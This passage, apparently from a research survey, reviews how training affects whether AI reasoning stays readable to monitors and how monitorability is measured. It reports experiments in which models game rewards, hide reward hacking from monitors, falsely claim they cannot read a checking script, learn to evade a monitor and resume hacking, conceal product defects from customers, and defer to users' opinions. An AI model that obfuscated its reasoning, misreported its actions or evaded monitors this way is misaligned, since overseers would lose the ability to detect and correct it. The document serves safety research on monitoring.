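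For example, a model might be able to answer correctly only by reading the answer from a file. Suppose its reward is 1 for a correct answer, but 0 if the output mentions the file. The output mentions the file 80% of the time when the reasoning discusses it openly and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If every answer is correct, the average reward is 0.2 when the reasoning discusses the file and 0.9 when it doesn't. Training therefore favors reasoning that doesn't discuss the file, even though the grader never sees the reasoning. If the model later learns to keep the file out of its output regardless of its reasoning, the reward is 1 either way and this pressure disappears. By then, reasoning that openly discusses the file may already be rare, and the reward would not bring it back.

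The output term can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns not to mention the file in its output may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Experiments with penalties on outputs

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) call these effects feedback spillover. Spillover is conditional when it occurs because later words depend on earlier ones, and parametric when it occurs because the reasoning and output share weights. They tested for it in three tasks, averaging ten runs for each result. They also applied the output's test to the reasoning, but only as a measurement and never as part of the reward.

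In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a Python script that checked it. The researchers randomized the correct answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read it from the script. One version of the penalty applied to outputs containing the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. In another version, a language model penalized outputs that mentioned reading the script's code.

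In the polynomial task, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the fully expanded derivative. In the hint task, a model answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint, such as a remark attributed to a professor. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the hint.

The table shows what happened to the reasoning under the penalty alone and under the penalty with two remedies designed to block the two kinds of spillover.

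| Task | Reasoning with penalty alone | Reasoning with both remedies | Reward with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Mentions reading the script less often | No spillover | High |
| Polynomials | Expanded derivative disappears | Expanded derivative mostly returns | Unchanged |
| Hints | Mentions the hint much less often | Mentions it about as often as with no penalty | Close to zero |

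The hint task gives clear evidence of obfuscation because the model kept giving answers it could only have taken from the hint. In the terminal task, the version with a language model as judge is more convincing than the version with a forbidden word, because a model could replace "verifier" with a synonym that any reader would understand.

The polynomial result isn't obfuscation. A reader of the researchers' summary pointed out that if the expanded derivative is missing from the reasoning, the model hasn't written it, so the penalty has removed the behavior it targeted. The team agreed and now treats the task as an example of an output penalty changing how a model reasons.

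The team had reported results for an earlier version of the terminal task in *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. They made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly by adding a random number to its answer, then penalized the model for talking about reading the checking code. With the penalty, the model's pass rate was 11 percentage points lower. In most attempts, its output claimed that it couldn't read the code, even though it read it in the same turn.

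These runs lasted 10,000 attempts. In a single run of 40,000, the model passed 87% of the time, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the judge's score for such talk in the reasoning fell to 0.05. Longer training may reduce how much performance the model loses through concealment, though one run is weak evidence. The researchers also say they didn't have to search for the effect, because the first words they tried penalizing in the output soon became rare in the reasoning or vanished from it.

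In all these tasks, the model could succeed without writing down what the penalty discouraged. Drori and colleagues note that their results fit earlier findings that models don't obfuscate reasoning they need for the task. Their models omitted unnecessary steps, or wrote that they had used one method when they had clearly used another. Obfuscation learned from output supervision may also generalize to unseen tasks, as it did in a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues that Anwar and colleagues cite.

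### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy, called mind and face, uses one model with weights φ to write the reasoning and another with weights ψ to write the output. Changes to ψ can't alter the reasoning, which removes parametric spillover. But the update for φ still depends on T − P, so the reasoning model learns to write whatever leads the other model to produce clean outputs.

The other remedy, reward targeting, leaves the penalty out of the reasoning term. Combining the two gives the updates

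$$\phi:\; \mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x)\big], \qquad \psi:\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(o \mid x,z)\big].$$

The reasoning model now learns only from whether the answers are correct, and the output model learns to give correct answers without the penalized content. Reward targeting alone would stop the penalty from reinforcing silent reasoning, but the output term would still change weights that the reasoning depends on.

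The conference abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning they improve monitorability or task performance without worsening the other. Drori and colleagues claim less in their own summary, reporting comparable or better performance in only two of the three tasks. On the hint task, each remedy kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward, and combining them brought the reward close to zero. That reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, so a value near zero could mean that the model answered wrongly, or that it answered correctly but still mentioned the hint. In either case, the model had not learned to answer correctly while avoiding the penalty.

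Reward targeting also requires a reward that can be split into a part for the task and a part for appearance, P. Many developers train on the scores of a preference model, which gives each response a single number. If people prefer a response partly because it is right and partly because it sounds honest, that number combines both reasons, so there is no separate P to remove.

### Imitation and training on documents

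Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate text written by an earlier one. For an example with reasoning z* and output o*, imitation training maximizes

$$\log \pi_\theta(z^* \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(o^* \mid x, z^*),$$

which raises the probability of every word of the example's reasoning. If the earlier model left its motives out of its reasoning, the new model learns to do the same, even if no grader ever sees the new model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the habit, as Baker and colleagues point out.

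They mention deliberative alignment as a possible source of such examples, as do Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI uses this method to teach models to reason about its safety policies. Developers select reasoning partly for its content and train the model to imitate it. Both groups argue the point without testing it in an experiment. A reader of a Redwood Research post suggested that imitation might do harm even when the earlier model was monitorable, by teaching the new one that reasoning should look nice. The reader added that without such examples the model might fall back on the style of ordinary outputs, which might not be any more faithful.

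There is experimental evidence that training on documents can affect a model's reasoning without supplying any examples of reasoning. Anwar and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reproduce a 2026 experiment by Haskins and colleagues. One set of invented documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Another described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a shutdown that would follow if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained obfuscated reasoning, and no reward was based on the reasoning.

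Before this training, the model denied a defect in 0.7% of the cases where there was one. Afterwards it did so in 55.6%, and a monitor recognized only 39.5% of these denials as deceptive. The figures compare the final model with one trained on neither set of documents, so they don't isolate the effect of the documents about monitoring.

### Length penalties

A length penalty acts directly on the reasoning, regardless of its content. If the reward is T − μ|z|, where |z| is the number of words, a sentence of k words increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than μk. With μ = 0.001, a 20-word sentence has to raise that chance by more than two percentage points. Working out an intermediate result might do that, but a remark that editing the test would be easier than fixing the code probably would not, even though monitoring depends on such remarks.

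Anwar and colleagues measured the effect by training GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A language model rated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, and the score below is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
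| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

On the science questions, the average length fell from about 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by only 8%. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary for following the argument. But the score measures whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer, on questions where there was little to hide. It doesn't show whether remarks about motives were removed.

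Guan and colleagues find that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, which suggests that length penalties make reasoning somewhat harder to monitor. But in the experiments in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, letting models write more during training sometimes led to smaller gains in monitorability, even when it improved their performance.

### Displayed summaries and selective repairs

If a company shows users a summary of the reasoning and asks which of two responses they prefer, the summary can influence their choice. A user who reads that the model considered making up a source will probably choose the other response. Training on such choices puts pressure on the reasoning even if the company never grades it. Korbak and colleagues add that this could also happen through a preference model that is given only outputs. It could learn to penalize output features that often accompany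 reasoning users dislike, and spillover could then carry the penalty back to the reasoning. Neither they nor Baker and colleagues report an experiment on this.

The concern about selective repairs also rests only on argument. Baker and colleagues disclose that OpenAI used its reasoning monitor to decide which bugs in its training tasks to investigate and fix. This favors exploits that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues call the effect a very small evolutionary pressure, and Korbak and colleagues note that it could build up over several training runs.

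A rough calculation supports "very small", at least while models are inconsistent. Suppose a model exploits a bug in 50 attempts and has a 90% chance of staying silent about it each time. If the attempts are independent and the monitor catches every mention, the chance that the bug goes unnoticed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. One mention is enough to get the bug fixed, and the fix also ends the reward for exploiting it silently. The danger comes from bugs that a model almost never mentions, perhaps because exploiting them takes no thought.

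### How much the indirect routes matter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared some of these routes with accidental grading in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The review responds to OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several released models to graders during training and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood thinks it very plausible that imitation of earlier models and spillover from outputs each matter more than this small amount of grading. It warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from reasoning, because that might not be enough to preserve monitorability.

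Simple arithmetic suggests this judgment is reasonable. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. If it had subtracted a full point for open reasoning every time, the average disadvantage of open reasoning would have been 0.015 points. A one-point output penalty checked on every attempt would create the same average disadvantage if open reasoning led to a penalized output just 1.5 percentage points more often than silent reasoning. In the invented file example, the difference was 70 percentage points. Real penalties cover many kinds of content, and most are relevant to few attempts, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

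Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar guess about Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). He believes that Anthropic's models put much less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He attributes this more to the models' weak distinction between reasoning and output than to accidental grading, because the models sometimes think in the output, where training acts on their thinking directly. He also finds it plausible that examples used early in training teach models to leave some reasoning unwritten. This is an informed guess based on differences between companies' models, which also differ in many other ways.

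Measurements from large training runs are less alarming. Guan and colleagues tracked early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning. They scored monitorability by multiplying how often a monitor detected a given property when it was present by how often it correctly cleared cases where the property was absent. In both runs the average score rose early and then largely held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. The score mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but they concede that the boundary protecting ungraded reasoning is "porous".

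*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports a similar pattern in two small models that received rewards only for accuracy and format. In the first 300 training steps, the best score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 with mathematics data to +0.09 with all the data combined. But training one of the models on science questions significantly lowered its scores on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance, although its reward did not penalize how an output looked.

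These results make a rapid, general collapse unlikely under the training methods of 2025. They are weaker evidence against spillover. In Drori and colleagues' experiments, spillover removed only what the output penalty targeted, so it could barely affect an average over many properties. The results also predate the drop in monitorability that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. To find out whether output penalties contributed to that drop, a developer would have to train a large model with and without them and compare the reasoning. Drori and colleagues recommend something similar.

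Accidental grading is still worth preventing because doing so takes little work. Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught Anthropic's faulty training tasks fairly reliably. Blocking the indirect routes would require larger changes, such as using separate models for reasoning and output or replacing training data that came from earlier models.

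## Training explanations to be useful to an auditor

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded can at best stop training from making it less informative. Some researchers instead reward reasoning that helps an auditor check an answer, predict the model's behavior or notice what influenced it. Those who prefer to leave reasoning ungraded object that a model might learn to earn these rewards without disclosing anything more. Testing with the same monitor, behavior and tasks used in training can't settle this, because a model that had only learned to satisfy the scorer would also pass. Results with a new monitor, behavior or task are better evidence.

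In an early attempt, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. A "helpful" version earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version earned it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They trained the verifier on solutions from both versions. People with little time became better at judging the helpful version's solutions, although the reward used no human judgments. However, accuracy rose only about half as much as it did under training for correct answers alone. People also became worse at judging the sneaky version's solutions, so optimizing for a checker's approval can make wrong reasoning more convincing.

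### Rewarding predictions about altered inputs

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do if the input were different. The model reads an input x, writes reasoning r and answers y. A second model, the simulator g, sees all three along with an altered input x′, and guesses the first model's answer y′ to x′. The reasoning scores

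$$\mathbf 1\big[g(x, r, y, x') = y'\big],$$

which is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. In most experiments, x contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer, and x′ was the same question without the cue. To score well, the reasoning has to reveal when the cue changed the answer and must not blame the cue when it didn't. The model may go on deferring to professors as long as it admits doing so.

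When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes successful rewrites more likely and the misleading text less likely. This method reached a monitoring score of 78% in two hours, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same score took more than ten hours.

In one example, the user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that a husband had saved for himself, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but justified answering "no" by saying that the act was minor. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

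Training raised the monitoring score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets with cues. This score combines how often the monitor recognizes answers that a cue changed with how often it correctly clears the others. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answer did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Training also beat the best alternative that left the model's weights unchanged. It scored 25 points higher than prompting Qwen3-235B for faithful reasoning and 35 points higher than changing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

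The table shows monitoring scores before and after training, mostly on material that training had not included.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same dataset | gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 79 |
| Science questions | gpt-oss-20b | 55 | 90 |
| Everyday ethics | gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 64 |
| Medical exams | gpt-oss-20b | 25 | 72 |
| New cues favoring an answer | Qwen3-235B | 35 | 70 |
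| Cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53 | 57 |

The results on new cues and datasets, together with the low false-alarm rate, are reasonable evidence that the model had not just learned a stock confession. Training clearly failed for the cues in the last row, which marked an answer as incorrect. These cues were included in training, and the model learned to disclose their influence on the training questions but rarely did so on new ones.

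The method also helped little with changes more general than a cue, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". Simulator accuracy rose by about two points on the sentence task and not at all on general-knowledge questions. On two other datasets, it rose because the model's answers became more consistent, while its reasoning became no more helpful. Skill at disclosing cues didn't transfer to these general changes. In another experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue to the altered input, so the model had to explain in advance how an unseen cue would affect it and could only guess which cue to discuss. The method apparently works when the model can tell which feature of the input needs explaining.

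Each experiment also used one simulator both to supply the reward and to measure the result, so the results provide little evidence about new monitors. The reward gives extra weight to reasoning when the simulator guesses correctly with it and wrongly without it, which usually happens only if the cue changed the answer. If that weight is too large, the model learns to follow cues more often, so Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the influence of cues roughly constant.

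### Disclosing a wider range of influences

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, extend this kind of training to open-ended questions and to four kinds of added text: relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform and an incentive to deceive. They first note that success is hard to measure, because a model that gives a suggested answer might have given it without the suggestion, and a monitor that attributes the answer to the suggestion would then be wrong. An auditor wants to know the monitor's causal recall, which is the share of answers caused by the suggestion that the monitor attributes to it.

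Nobody can observe this directly, because a single attempt can't run both with and without the suggestion. Fu and colleagues show that it must still lie within certain limits. Let p₁ and p₀ be how often the answer occurs with and without the suggestion, let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and let T be the share of these answers that the monitor attributes to the suggestion when the suggestion is present. If p₁ is larger than p₀, causal recall r satisfies

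$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

For example, suppose a suggestion raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 80%. Of 100 attempts with the suggestion, 80 give the answer, and the suggestion caused at least 60 of them. Suppose it caused exactly 60, and the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 to it. If all 48 are among the 60, causal recall is 80%. If 20 of the 48 are answers the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. The usual measure gives the upper limit, so it can overstate a monitor's causal recall.

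They then trained models in three ways. In the first, a copy of the model receives private instructions to describe the role of the added text, and the model learns to imitate the copy's reasoning and answers without seeing the instructions. In the second, the model writes its own reasoning, and a copy with the private instructions supplies the word-by-word predictions that training moves it toward. The third is reinforcement learning with a judge that reads the reasoning and the answer separately:

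| Answer shows the targeted behavior | Reasoning attributes it to the added text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

This reward gives a model more points for being open about bad behavior than for behaving well. When the model has an incentive to deceive, an honest answer earns no points, while a lie with an openly stated motive earns 4. A developer who used this reward to make a model easier to audit might also make it more willing to deceive.

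Fu and colleagues tested the models on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, using three monitors that had not been the training judge. The scores in the table are based on the lower limit of causal recall multiplied by the monitor's accuracy on attempts without the targeted behavior.

| Model | Monitor | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Word-by-word guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
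| Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.4 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Llama3.3-70B | 56.0 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B | 68.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.3-70B | 55.2 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 45.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Llama3.3-70B | 39.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 39.7 |

Across all three monitors, the lower-limit score rose in 26 of 27 comparisons and the upper-limit score rose in all 27. This is some of the best evidence that such gains hold across different monitors, though their size varies. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral's score by 25 points when one monitor scored its reasoning and by 6 points when another scored the same reasoning.

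A rise in both limits doesn't prove that the true value rose. Proving that would require the trained model's lower-limit score to exceed the original model's upper-limit score. This happens in 14 of the 27 comparisons before allowing for sampling error, and in several of those the margin is less than a point. The test tasks were new, but they used the same four kinds of influence as the training data. Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor, the case where the hands-off objection is strongest.

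### Changing the weight update instead of the reward

A developer can avoid creating a new score by leaving the reward unchanged. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) want information from the prompt to reach the answer through the reasoning, and they treat a direct route from prompt to answer as a shortcut. The model writes its attempts and earns its rewards as usual, but they change how training then adjusts the weights.

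| Method | What changes during the weight update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The answer draws on the prompt as usual, but training doesn't reinforce that connection |
| CoT gradient | Only computation at the positions of the reasoning affects the weights |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's representation of the prompt, so that shortcuts from it become less reliable |

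In one task, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model copied wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In another task, Gemma3-4B repaired code and earned reward for passing visible tests. Under every method, it learned to pass nearly all of them by writing a table of the expected outputs, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The table almost never appeared in the model's reasoning under ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it appeared far more often under the other three methods. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

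This helps an auditor less than one might expect from the figures. In the published example, the trained models write about ordinary repairs in their reasoning and then draft the code, including the table that anyone reading the submitted code would see. The reasoning now matches the output better, but it doesn't explain why the model chose to cheat.

Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. Models trained with CoT gradient followed the hints about as often as models trained in the ordinary way. As training continued, the ordinarily trained models became less likely to acknowledge the hints they followed, while explicit acknowledgment remained stable with CoT gradient. Implicit mentions, which in the arithmetic task meant only that the hinted number appeared in the reasoning, settled at about 90%. Because the training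 included no hints, it can't have taught the model to acknowledge them. The two masks required too much compute to run at this scale.

The mask blocks the direct route from the prompt to the answer but leaves an indirect one. The answer can draw on the model's activations at each word of the reasoning, and the model used the prompt to compute those activations. A hint could therefore reach the answer through them without appearing in the written reasoning, much as a concept score can carry information beyond its concept. To test for this, an auditor could give only the written reasoning to a different model and see how well it predicts the answer. Jia and colleagues used a measure of this kind, and it also improved.

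### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for the information it carries about the output, and they tested whether this prevents obfuscation when the reward also includes a monitor. For each prompt x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for attempt i compares how probable its output oᵢ is after its own reasoning with how probable that output is on average across all n pieces:

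$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right],$$

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the difference in logarithms is about 0.83 before the adjustment for length. If the output had probability 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because this particular reasoning would reveal nothing special about it.

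Small Qwen models were trained on three tasks that could be hacked. In a coding task, the model could write code that passed only the tests it had seen. In a math task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, where a trivial statement would pass the syntax check. A monitor read the prompt and the model's reasoning, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor judged it honest.

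In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning became misleading even without the monitor in the reward, which counts against relying on the hands-off approach alone. Adding the monitor to the reward led to worse results on all three tasks. The coding model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to evade the monitor and returned to hacking.

With the information reward, the monitor stayed accurate. The coding model stopped hacking, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model hacked less but didn't stop. For example, on a problem about melting snowballs, a model trained without the information reward reasoned to one half but answered −50, which the grader accepted. The model trained with the reward reasoned to one half and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was one fifth, so this model was also wrong, but its reasoning matched its answer.

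In these main experiments, the monitor that supplied part of the reward also measured the outcome. A separate language model rated the reasoning's coverage from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The information reward gave the best rating on every task. But in coding and mathematics, the monitor reward also raised the rating while making the reasoning more deceptive. Evidently, a plausible false account can look complete, so these ratings are weak evidence of disclosure.

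Anwar and colleagues also tried to get models to exploit the information reward. They told GPT-OSS-120B that its evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and its estimated information rose by about a quarter. They judged explicit attempts to game the reward to be rare, at about 1%, and considered the increase in estimated information too small to matter.

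A harder test rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. Without the information reward, the model skipped steps in its reasoning, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its solutions, although about 60% were correct. With the information reward, the results varied across five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its work clearly. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, for instance by inserting mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that nobody else could decode, and its accuracy collapsed.

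This last model had by far the highest estimated information. The result supports the hands-off objection, because the reasoning that scored best was the least useful to an auditor. This happened because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative if the model can read it. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, but they have not tried it. The prompt also made this problem more likely by encouraging the model to reason in several languages.

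### A separate training stage

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues remove the task reward and the monitor reward, and use the information reward in a separate training stage. They set three requirements for such a stage. It should improve the least informative reasoning as well as the average. It should preserve useful abilities and avoid arbitrary changes in behavior. It should not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning to evade a monitor.

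The objective covers the first two:

$$\max_\theta\; \text{LCVaR}_\alpha\big(r^{\text{MI}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

LCVaR averages the information reward over the least informative 75% of the reasoning (the share α), so a model gains nothing by improving reasoning that is already clear. To discourage private codes, the constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change. Anwar and colleagues admit that no training objective can guarantee the third requirement, but they try to support it by leaving monitors out of training.

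They first tried to repair damaged models. One was a coding model that had learned to hack and to hide it from a monitor.

| | Before repair | Information reward alone | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hack | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solve the task | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

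With the constraint, hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from better behavior. When the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the old model, the old model tended to write correct code too, so the repair had mainly changed which reasoning the model wrote. The researchers call this replacement. In what they call revelation, a model behaves as before but exposes its strategy. An auditor would welcome either, but only revelation shows that the model discloses more about the same behavior. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

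The customer-service model that had learned to conceal defects from invented documents improved more. It denied a defect in 24.5% of the relevant cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor detected 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%. For a model that had learned to write shorter reasoning, the repair restored 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate science questions, 42% on a test of many subjects and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping at least 72% of the reduction in length. The training had used only science questions, so the benefit carried over to new tasks but was smaller there.

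The strongest answer to the worry about new monitors comes from an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had not been deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained it on prompts from three safety benchmarks without telling it which responses counted as unsafe. Two monitors not used in training then read part of the model's reasoning on held-out questions and predicted whether its response would be safe. The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy before and after the model was trained. Guessing would score 50%.

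| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

The reward didn't depend on the monitors or the labels of unsafe behavior, so the model can't have learned to satisfy either. The gains are modest, though, and these models had no incentive to mislead anyone.

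A general reward for information doesn't reliably get a model to state the fact an auditor cares about. In an earlier version of the work on obfuscation, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on prompts that sometimes contained clues that the model was taking a test. The share of reasoning that mentioned being tested rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with a strong constraint on output changes, but fell to 7.2% with a weak one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that mentioned it more had become more open or had noticed more tests.

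Anwar and colleagues provide the one direct measurement for the requirement about manipulation. After the shortened reasoning was repaired, they found no meaningful improvement in the model's ability to control its reasoning on science questions, once they had adjusted for the reasoning's length. This is somewhat reassuring, but science questions give a model little incentive to hide anything. They leave to future work whether the gains would last through further training or new pressure to evade a monitor.

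## Testing whether an explanation still informs an auditor

Training can change how informative a model's reasoning is without visibly changing its answers, so a developer has to measure this separately. Guan and colleagues built a set of tests to do so, and other researchers have since used parts of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the set as 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. In each one, a monitor predicts some property of a model's behavior, and the developer can check the prediction independently.

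### Scoring a monitor

The monitor flags some share of the attempts that have the property and clears some share of the attempts that don't. The score is the product of these two shares. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also uses this score.

Suppose a model cheats in 5 of 100 attempts. A monitor that never raises a flag is right 95% of the time, but it scores 0 because it catches no cheating. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72.

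Because the score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, a developer can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. But an auditor also needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which does depend on the cheating rate. If a model cheats in 100 of 100,000 attempts, the monitor that scores 0.72 catches 80 cheats and wrongly flags 9,990 honest attempts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

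### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, the experimenter adds something to the prompt, such as a hint to a graduate-level science question, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the addition changed the model's behavior. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores the monitor with the same formula that Fu and colleagues give for the upper limit on causal recall.

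A monitor that always reports that the hint influenced the answer gets a perfect score under this formula, so the test also has to measure how often the monitor correctly reports no influence when there was no hint. Fu and colleagues found that this rate varied little between the versions of a model they compared. They also point out that the test doesn't count a hint as an influence if the model considers it at length but gives the same answer it would have given without it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* leaves out cases where the added text changed the output less than 5% of the time, so its scores can't show whether a model discloses rare influences.

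Results on intervention tests differ widely. In one test, Scruples, the model makes moral judgments while the user suggests a wrong one. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, although most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable overall. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of the evaluations on twelve models and found that scores on Scruples clustered near the bottom of the scale. Scores clustered near the top on another intervention test, where stored information about a user could influence the model's advice, so an average of the two tests would not represent the results on either.

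A process test uses a task with few possible solutions. In one such test, by Van Deventer and colleagues, experts listed the theorems that each possible solution to a physics question requires. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and named the theorems the model had applied. A correct answer counted as monitorable if the monitor named every theorem required by at least one listed solution. Most of the twelve models scored close to the maximum. But the score measured only how often the monitor found a complete solution, so a monitor could do well by naming theorems that the model never used.

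In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the output that the experimenter can measure. In one example, a model is given a question about a chart, but the experimenter has removed the image. The monitor reads the reasoning and predicts whether the model will say the chart is missing or answer as though it had seen one. Baker and colleagues' comparison of monitors on known coding hacks had the same basic design. OpenAI found that reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting across all three kinds of test.

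### Longer reasoning and follow-up questions

Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a developer can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasons at length can match a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computation, which is another form of the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend, so the size of this tax is uncertain.

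An auditor can also question a model after it has answered. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the conversation and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors made better predictions when given the reasoning that models wrote in response, especially when the original reasoning was short. The final reply alone helped less. The models apparently disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies to the user. These results are preliminary, but the method suits an investigation because the auditor needs to use it only in suspicious cases.

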